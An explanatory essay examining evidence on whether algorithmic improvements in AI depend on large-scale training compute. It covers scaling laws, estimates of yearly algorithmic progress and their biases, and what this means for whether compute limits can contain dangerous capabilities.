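# Do algorithmic advances matter without large-scale compute? The evidence and what it implies for AI danger

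## Compute, algorithms and how progress in each is measured

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network on data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, attributes progress in these systems to three inputs: computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data. "Algorithms" covers both the design of the network and the method for training it. Developers have been adding compute and improving algorithms at the same time for more than a decade, and researchers disagree about how far algorithmic progress depends on added compute. Some hold that a new algorithm adds little until somebody runs it on a very large amount of compute. If so, dangerous capabilities would arise first among the few organisations that own that much hardware,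 and limits on compute would contain them. Much of the disagreement depends on published figures for the speed of algorithmic progress, which are less reliable than they appear.

### Training a model and running it

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations performed per second. Chips that sustain 10^15 FLOP/s take 10^5 seconds, a little over a day, to perform 10^20 FLOP.

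A language model's training compute is well approximated by 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train. The largest training runs use millions of times more. In December 2026, Our World in Data, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, put the highest estimate at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also estimated that training compute among notable models had grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the notable models have no compute estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models.

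Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes the resulting model, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that post-training teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Epoch's figures are meant to cover both stages, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

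Running a trained model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token it processes. This is small compared with training compute unless millions of people use the model or it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer. Developers can improve a model's answers by having it reason for longer, without retraining it, and training compute does not account for that improvement.

### Scaling laws

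Loss is a convenient measure of pretraining. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. Lower is better, and a model that assigned the right token a probability of 1/20 every time would have a loss of 3.0. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

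Loss falls with compute in a strikingly regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall:

L = E + k × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants k and α come from experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small transformers (the network design behind nearly all current language models) and got

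L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

At 10^16 FLOP this gives a loss of 4.70, of which 2.80 is reducible. At 10^17 FLOP the loss is 4.16, of which 2.26 is reducible. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the remaining reducible loss, so halving the reducible loss takes around 1,700 times as much compute.

Those constants belong to one setup. The best-known scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 and named after their model Chinchilla, used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues rearrange it to give the compute needed for a chosen loss: C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5. By this formula, a loss of 2.69 requires 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and halving the reducible part, to reach 2.19, requires about 90 times as much. The earlier figure was 1,700 times for what sounds like the same improvement, which is a reason not to apply an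 exponent from one study to another.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A scaling law describes a single method, so researchers compare two methods by how much compute the better one saves. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed very different ways of improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning it to use a web browser. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the model would need to perform as well without it. Most of the improvements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

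If an old method needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10^20, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. This number is meaningful only relative to the old method, called the reference algorithm. The same new method might have a gain of 3 over last year's best practice and 100 over that of 2012.

Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP does as well as the old method with C FLOP. In the example, f(3 × 10^20) = 3. This does not determine f at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It could be 3 again, or 30, or less than 1, which would mean the new method is worse at that scale.

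### Estimating a yearly rate

Outsiders rarely know which improvements went into a commercial model, so they cannot add up the gains one by one. Instead, they estimate the total improvement and subtract the contribution of compute. If models improved over a year by as much as a twelvefold increase in compute would have brought, and compute actually grew fourfold, they call the remaining factor of 3 "algorithmic progress". Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain.

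A remainder of this kind includes the effects of everything nobody measured, such as better training data, as well as mistakes in the compute estimates. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because some of the gain comes from data.

There are two common ways to estimate the remainder. One is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and see how fast the compute they needed fell. In an example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. The method is easy to follow but gives very inaccurate results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of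 the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a fivefold gain per month, or 5^12 (some 240 million) per year.

The other way is to fit one statistical model to many AI models at once. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this with about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured the models' losses on standard text datasets or took them from published papers. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data, and multiplied each quantity by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. Under this formula, a 2020 model performs as if it had more parameters and data than a 2015 model with the same actual amounts of both. The fitted growth of the two factors gives the rate of progress. After trying around 90 versions of the formula, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had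 halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3.

Extended over nine years, the trend comes to a factor of about 22,000. (Later papers often apply this number to 2012–2023, the span of the dataset, but Ho and colleagues count from 2014.) Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, and they estimate that 60–95% of the improvement in performance came from scaling. The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain even half that size. Ho and colleagues explicitly warn that the trend is not evidence that one could now train an extremely small model to match a much larger one.

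The study became the standard reference, and other estimates followed. In February 2026 Epoch AI published a review of them by Anson Ho, the study's first author. Central estimates for work that mostly reflects pretraining ranged from 3-fold to about 20-fold a year, and the error bars together spanned 1.1 to 300. Ho's best guess, which included post-training, was around 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho added that this guess might change from one day to the next. Some of the more concrete evidence for it comes from comparing two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge, and the difference works out at 2- to 5-fold a year, which is well inside Ho's range but below the best guess. No consensus figure has emerged since. In September 2026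 Cunningham and colleagues listed 3, 3.5 and 10 among the available estimates and used 3 for their own calculations.

### Whitfill's objection

Ho's review also concedes a serious problem with the 2024 study. The study's fitted formula makes algorithm quality depend only on the date, which treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that developers differ in quality and choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. Unmeasured algorithm quality is therefore likely to be correlated with scale, and the statistical fit cannot separate their effects.

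The error can make estimates of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, and the estimate is too low. If good algorithms let developers train on less data, the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated a world in which data efficiency improves by 45% a year. The usual method gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

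One clue to which case holds is that experiments that vary the data while keeping the algorithm fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for data, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from their historical sample. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so to a first approximation their rate is about nine times too high. If the same correction also applied to parameters, a halving time of 8.4 months would become more than six years.

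That is probably too harsh. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument and grants that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is that Ho and colleagues mostly left the irreducible loss out of their formulas. This lowers the measured effect of data, but it also lowers the measured effect of time, and the rate of progress is the ratio of the two. They report that including the irreducible loss hardly changes their halving times.

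A later study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), allows for some of the differences between developers by giving each major developer its own efficiency term. It covers 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Progress shared by the whole field came to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or 3 to 4 times a year, which is close to the older figure. The differences between developers were much larger, up to 61-fold. The spread that worried Whitfill is therefore real, but allowing for it did not make the progress disappear. The correction is incomplete because, even after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, and this remaining difference could also be tied to scale.

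### One gain for every scale

The yearly rates also rest on the assumption that an improvement is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, the multiplier grows with the date but does not depend on the model's size, so an improvement that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 at 10^20 FLOP must do the same at 10^26 FLOP. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, better algorithms shift the whole line to the left without changing its slope. Cunningham and colleagues call such progress "scale-free" and also rely on this assumption, though they note evidence against it.

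Estimates that rely on this assumption can appear to confirm it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer's gain over earlier designs was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2 at 10^25 FLOP and by 6.6 at 10^22. They had modelled the transformer as cutting the loss by a fixed percentage, which on their fitted curves is worth nearly the same multiple of compute at every scale, so the similar figures don't show that scale hardly matters. Earlier evidence from image recognition had already suggested a problem, since the measured halving time there can differ by a factor of ten depending on the level of performance chosen. Ho discussed this in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) and noted that a statistical model in effect averages over the levels to get a single rate.

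Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate gains that depend on scale. Suppose that mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25. A developer that adopted it and then scaled up from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP would seem to make steady algorithmic progress for years without inventing anything further. A developer that stayed at 10^20 FLOP would gain only 10%.

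It is hard to tell from the historical record which of the two pictures is right. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the scaling exponents could differ or change over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they chose. Measuring how a gain varies with scale requires training the old and new methods side by side at several sizes.

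## Four things the claim can mean

The claim that algorithms matter little without large-scale compute can mean at least four things. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others, so each needs its own name and an exact definition. Two of the definitions use the gain function f(C) from the previous section. If the old method is trained with compute C, the new method needs C/f(C) to do equally well.

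1. Strict inertness: a new algorithm adds nothing until somebody runs it on a large amount of training compute. That is, f(C) is 1 or less for every C below some high threshold.
2. Scale-dependence: a new algorithm adds something at small scale and much more at large scale. Here f(C) is above 1 even when C is small, and it rises with C.
3. Discovery: researchers cannot find good algorithms, or cannot confirm that they are good, without a large amount of experimental compute (the FLOP they spend on trying out ideas). This puts no condition on f.
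4. Danger: no algorithm can reach a harmful level of capability without a large amount of training compute.

Strict inertness and scale-dependence compare a new method with an old one, and the discovery claim is about how much compute research takes. Only the danger claim is about a level of capability. It covers every possible algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet, so it is hard to establish. Anyone who expects limits on compute to contain dangerous AI needs this claim to be true.

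Testing these claims also requires putting a number on "large". A training run of 10^21 FLOP is expensive for a university group but uses roughly a millionth of the compute of the largest known run.

### What Sutton claimed

The best-known source of the idea is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge of the problem into their programs. This worked for a while, but simpler methods that could use far more computation later did better. In 1997, for example, a chess program built on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting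 cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually get to do so.

This is advice about which algorithms to develop. Sutton recommends search and learning because they keep improving as computation grows, which would make little sense if the choice of algorithm didn't matter. He also writes that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", which contradicts strict inertness. The essay comes closest to scale-dependence, but Sutton compares styles of research over decades and doesn't measure how any method's advantage changes with compute.

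Sutton makes no claim about whether finding a good algorithm takes a lot of compute, and the essay doesn't discuss danger. Its central premise is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If that continues, many others will later be able to afford an amount of compute that only a few companies can afford today, which would make it harder to contain AI by restricting compute.

### Two formulas for capability

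Cunningham and colleagues express the disagreement about scale in two very simple formulas. Let A be the quality of the algorithm and T the training compute. The conventional assumption is

capability = A × T

Capability here is an index that would rise in proportion to training compute if algorithms did not change. Under this formula, a tenfold better algorithm raises capability by the same amount as ten times the compute, at every scale. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could raise capability indefinitely by improving A.

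Cunningham and colleagues think this formula is wrong, because the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues show gains that favour large scales. As an extreme alternative they propose

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose T is fixed at 100, in arbitrary units. Improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving it further, to 1,000 or to a million, does nothing, and capability stays at 10,000, which is T². Progress resumes only when T grows, and then it is fast: with A already at a million, ten times the compute brings a hundred times the capability.

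It would be easy to read this as strict inertness, but even under the extreme formula better algorithms pay off in full as long as A is below T. The formula implies a ceiling for each amount of compute, and how soon a developer hits the ceiling depends on how good the algorithms already are. The compute-equivalent gain makes this clearer. Take an old algorithm with A = 100 and a new one with A = 10,000:

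| Compute used with the old algorithm | Capability reached | Compute needed with the new algorithm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 100 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 1 million | 100 |

A researcher who compared these algorithms only at 100 units of compute would find the new one useless. Another who compared them only above a million units would find a constant gain of 100 and might well conclude that scale doesn't matter. Both measurements would be correct. The formula is a thought experiment, though, which Cunningham and colleagues do not fit to data.

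### How a gain grows with compute

Scaling laws lead to a less extreme version of the same idea. Suppose that the old and new methods have the same irreducible loss, and that their reducible losses are a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one. If the old method uses compute C and the new one uses C′, they perform equally well when

a × C^(−α) = b × C′^(−β)

Solving for C′ gives

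C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

and the gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The first factor is a constant, so the gain is proportional to C^(1 − α/β). If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing with C for as long as both scaling laws hold.

Even a small difference between exponents matters. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the gain is proportional to C^(1/6), where C is the old method's compute, so each million-fold rise in C multiplies the gain by ten. (These exponents are illustrative. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents that are further apart for the transformer and an older design.) The growth rate also depends on which method's compute is used. In terms of the new method's compute, C′, the same gain grows as C′^(β/α − 1), or C′^0.2,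 so a million-fold rise in C′ multiplies it by about 16.

Two scaling laws with different exponents always cross somewhere, and below the crossing point the new method is worse than the old one. If the methods in this example cross at 10^14 FLOP, the new one has a gain of 10 at 10^20 FLOP and 100 at 10^26. If the exponents stay the same but the methods cross at 10^26 FLOP, the new method needs ten times as much compute as the old one to match what the old one does with 10^20. An algorithm's gain can therefore grow with compute whether or not the algorithm is useful at small scale.

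Scale-dependence therefore does not entail strict inertness. The two are incompatible as defined above, but people often use "scale-dependent" more loosely for any gain that grows with scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance "compute-dependent" if it brings large benefits at high compute but small benefits or harm at low compute. This definition covers both algorithms that are useless in small models and those that are just less useful there.

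Their experiments with small language models showed both kinds of behaviour. The compute-dependent changes they tested made the smaller models worse than the baseline, and the gap closed only as the models grew. Changes they had classed as compute-independent gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Gundlach and colleagues also found a gain at small scale, from an architecture whose advantage grows with compute. Even at around 10^15 FLOP, their modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older design. Strict inertness therefore describes some algorithms over some range of compute, but it is false as a general claim.

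### Why the danger claim needs its own argument

Suppose strict inertness were true, and every new algorithm were useless below 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with less compute would be limited to what existing methods can do with it, which might still include something harmful. Strict inertness therefore implies the danger claim only if existing methods are harmless on small amounts of compute, and that would have to be checked separately for each kind of harm.

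Scale-dependence can make dangerous capabilities reachable with less compute. The gain is the factor by which the compute requirement falls, so a gain that grows with C gives the largest reductions for capabilities that used to require the most compute. With the same illustrative exponents and the crossing point at 10^14 FLOP, a capability that used to require 10^20 FLOP now requires 10^19, a tenfold reduction. One that used to require 10^26 now requires 10^24, a hundredfold reduction. If serious danger used to begin at 10^26 FLOP, the new algorithm has brought it within reach of many more people. The largest developers benefit too, and their lead may well grow, but that does not prevent others from reaching a fixed level of capability.

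Discovering an algorithm can take far more compute than using it. A company might use 10^26 FLOP on experiments to arrive at a method that fits in a ten-page paper. Once the paper is published, other people need only the compute to run the method.

Scale-dependent algorithms are easier to discover with more compute. A researcher with little compute may be unable to tell a small gain from noise, or from the effect of tuning the old method a bit better. With more compute, the gain is larger and harder to miss. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, illustrates this with a hypothetical in which nobody had yet invented the transformer. In 2026 even a very bad implementation would be obviously better than the older design, because it might still have a gain of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one.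 Large developers will therefore plausibly find such algorithms first, but that doesn't mean only they can use them.

The danger claim could also be true if the other three were false. For example, researchers with small budgets might keep finding algorithms that triple efficiency at every scale, while harmful capabilities need so much compute that they remain far out of reach. The danger claim depends on how much compute the best available algorithm needs to reach a harmful level, so anyone arguing for it has to supply that figure.

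### An old idea that waited for hardware

One popular argument for the importance of compute is that some neural-network methods became useful only decades after their invention, when hardware had improved enough. Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network at a time, is one example. Sanderson and colleagues trace the basic idea to 1991. Some thirty years later, it was improving the training of very large language models. In a comparison that held compute per token equal, one such model trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary network. They say the benefits are greatest above 10^23 FLOP, where developers can spread a very large number of parameters across a lot of hardware.

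The history fits scale-dependence quite well and strict inertness rather badly, since the method was already useful in smaller models in 2017. The length of the delay is a poor measure of how much compute the idea needed, because engineers also had to work out how to run many experts in parallel. They developed ways of sharing the work evenly among the experts too, though researchers still debate whether those were necessary. Examples like this are also subject to selection bias, because people remember the old ideas that eventually worked and forget the ones that more hardware didn't help.

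### Chain-of-thought prompting

For a while, chain-of-thought prompting looked like a clear case of strict inertness. The technique gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by putting eight worked solutions in the prompt. They then tested models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

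| Model | Parameters | Correct without chain of thought | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense, and their scores fell. Wei and colleagues concluded that the technique helps only in models with around 100 billion parameters, but their own results include gains in smaller ones. The technique tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, and it raised the score of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 34.2% to 51.4% on a test of common sense.

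Researchers soon got chain-of-thought reasoning to work in models below the threshold. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), Magister, Mallinson and colleagues used distillation, training the smaller T5 XXL on reasoning written by the largest PaLM model. This raised its GSM8K score from 8.1% to 22.0%. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) got chain-of-thought reasoning to work in models with 0.3 billion parameters, and *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) did so in models with 0.125 billion. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reported that a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 46.8% on GSM8K by early 2025, level with the 2022 result for GPT-3, which had 350 times as many parameters.

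So the technique has some effect in small models. These results don't show whether it works with little compute, because the distilled models learned from much larger ones that somebody had to train first, and even a model with few parameters can take a lot of compute to train. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, built a reasoning model with 950 million parameters that scored 15.5 on AIME, a difficult maths competition, where somewhat larger open models had scored below 1. They pretrained it on 4.2 trillion tokens, which by the 6 × N × D rule takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 200 times as much as the one-billion-parameter example in the previous section. They present the approach as economical, and it is compared with that of the Qwen3 developers, who had a pretraining corpus of 36 trillion tokens.

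Whether larger models still benefit more from chain-of-thought depends on the baseline. Many current models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, which makes the measured benefit smaller. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two baselines. In one, the researchers asked for only the final answer, and in the other, they wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off a few words later.

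The study covered eight series of models, each from a single developer in several sizes. On a set of competition maths problems, larger models gained more in seven of the eight series with the first baseline, but in only four with the second. On a set of logic and language tasks, they gained more in six series with the first baseline and in all eight with the second. This is the problem of the reference algorithm again, and here it affects even the direction of the trend. But the old threshold of 100 billion parameters clearly no longer holds. None of the 29 models in the main panel had more than 35 billion, and the one-third that benefited most gained an average of 69 percentage points on GSM8K.

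The 2022 finding was roughly right about the models of 2022. The main change afterwards was in how developers trained small models, so an algorithm that fails at small scale may need better training data or another algorithm rather than more compute.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) challenges strict inertness more directly. Its Tiny Recursive Model has two layers and about 7 million parameters. The model keeps a draft answer and a working state. It updates the working state six times, then revises the draft, and goes through this cycle 48 times before giving its final answer.

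Jolicoeur-Martineau tested it on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles about coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees two or three examples of one grid turning into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The model solved 44.6% of the first version and 7.8% of the harder second version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model at the time, solved 37.0% and 4.9%, but xAI's Grok 4 solved 66.7% and 16.0%. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, which is at most about 10^21 FLOP at the chips' peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s each.

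A conventional network of 27 million parameters, trained on the same kind of puzzle data, is a more informative comparison than language models, whose developers trained them for other things. It scored 21.0% on the first version of ARC-AGI. With only 1,000 training examples, it solved none of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while the best version of the Tiny Recursive Model solved 87.4%. A change of algorithm made that difference at a very small scale. Finding the change didn't take much compute either, since the Sudoku experiments generally ran for less than 36 hours on a single chip.

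Making the network bigger lowered its scores. Going from two layers to four cut the Sudoku score to 79.5%, with the working state updated three times per cycle instead of six to keep the compute about equal. Adding a mixture of experts also made the results much worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise the training puzzles when there are so few of them. When data is the limiting factor, a gain may not grow with scale.

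Later work attributes less of the model's performance to recursion. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model achieves most of its performance at the first recursion step. A substantial part of the score comes from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. The model also depends completely on a learned label for each puzzle, so it must train on a puzzle before it can attempt it. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that models of this type had reached only single or low double-digit scores on the harder version of the benchmark by November 2025.

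The Tiny Recursive Model is still a sound counterexample to strict inertness, but it is almost irrelevant to the danger claim. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it separately for each type of puzzle, and the version that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes. The model gives one fixed answer to each question and cannot generate text, which Jolicoeur-Martineau left to future work.

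## How far the gains from new architectures grow with compute

Until the transformer appeared in 2017, the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it. To find out where the 22,000-fold gain reported by Ho and colleagues came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and tested several later improvements. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold.

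### Single changes in a small transformer

They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. In each experiment they replaced one modern component with an older one, retuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. This is a very poor loss, which a modern transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, or roughly a second of computation on an H100 chip.

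| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the signal before each layer | Normalising it afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

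(An optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters.)

None of these gains is large, and their combined effect was smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by undoing four of the changes at once: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains is 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T. Removing one part from a finished design also breaks its fit with the other parts, so a test that does this overstates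 what the part contributed.

The shortfall may be smaller than it appears, because the 1.33 and the 7.9 come from curves fitted to whole series of models, while the gains of the single components come from individual training runs. On individual runs, the four changes together gave 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55, and the step from the LSTM gave 5.9. The gain at this scale is below 10 by either method. Published estimates for things these experiments didn't test add less than another factor of 10.

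### The LSTM against the transformer

For the scaling experiments, they trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million, on the same web text with the same tokenizer. They chose learning rates separately for each architecture. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which were already several generations old. They then fitted a scaling law to the lowest loss each architecture reached at each amount of compute. The first section gave the curve for the modern transformer, with an exponent of 0.093. The other two are

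L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089) for the retro transformer

L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM

The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies that advantage by about 2.4. The two curves cross somewhere near 10^13 FLOP, which an H100 can perform in a hundredth of a second, so the LSTM is ahead only at scales that nobody uses.

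The two transformers, by contrast, have almost the same exponent. A tenfold increase in compute raises the modern version's gain over the retro version by only about a tenth. Replacing AdamW with the older optimizer also left the exponent nearly unchanged, although training became less stable. So the experiments found one change whose gain grows steeply with compute and several small changes whose gains hardly grow.

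### Extending the curves to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues next extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about the compute their trend line gives for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, the transformer's gain over the LSTM is 352-fold. This figure assumes the transformer splits its compute between parameters and data as developers did before 2022, because Gundlach and colleagues count the improvement in that split separately.

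The older division goes back to a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. They advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on bigger models, raising parameters in proportion to C^0.73 and data only in proportion to C^0.27. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues trained no models to measure this gain. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated how much compute the older advice wastes. Putting numbers into their formula gives:

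| Compute spent on Kaplan's advice | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.6 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 46 |

The gain shrinks as compute approaches about 10^19 FLOP, where the two recipes happen to agree, and grows beyond that point. This is an unusual kind of algorithmic progress, because it corrects a mistake that wasted more compute as developers scaled up. The mistake came partly from small experiments in which the Kaplan team left some parameters out of their count and used the same warm-up period for every model. Other extrapolations from small models might go wrong in similar ways.

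Multiplying 352 by 3.7 gives about 1,300. Mixture of experts and the smaller changes contribute a further factor of about 2.6, which brings the total gain between 2012 and 2023 to 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be measured in logarithms. Measured that way, two scale-dependent changes produced 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain (log 1,300 divided by log 3,360). The total gain is about 2.1-fold a year, somewhat below the 2.7 of Ho and colleagues. It is also smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could account for.

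These totals have fallen. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 gave a total of 6,930, with close to 90% from scale-dependent changes. Their November 2026 revision lowers the total to 3,360 but barely changes the share. They also worded the new abstract more cautiously, leaving out the total and writing that the scaling experiments "provide evidence" for the explanation rather than "reveal" it.

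### How much the extrapolation can bear

A halving is small compared with the uncertainty in the slopes. The largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured loss fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but those curves no longer fit the models they had trained. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress.

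Statistical error in the fits is small, at most 0.001 on each exponent. Poor tuning of the LSTM is a much more serious concern. The literature recommended training LSTMs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but when Gundlach and colleagues turned dropout off, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. According to their LSTM curve, achieving the same improvement by scaling would take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the entire gap between the LSTM and the transformer at small scale. If another setting is still badly tuned, and it matters more in larger models, the LSTM's true slope is steeper than the one they measured.

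The comparison may understate how well LSTMs scale, as the paper acknowledges, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning can shrink such gaps: researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because its training traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer worked on stretches of 128. But 128 tokens is very short for a transformer too, and the Kaplan team had attributed the transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts. The gap might well have been larger with longer texts.

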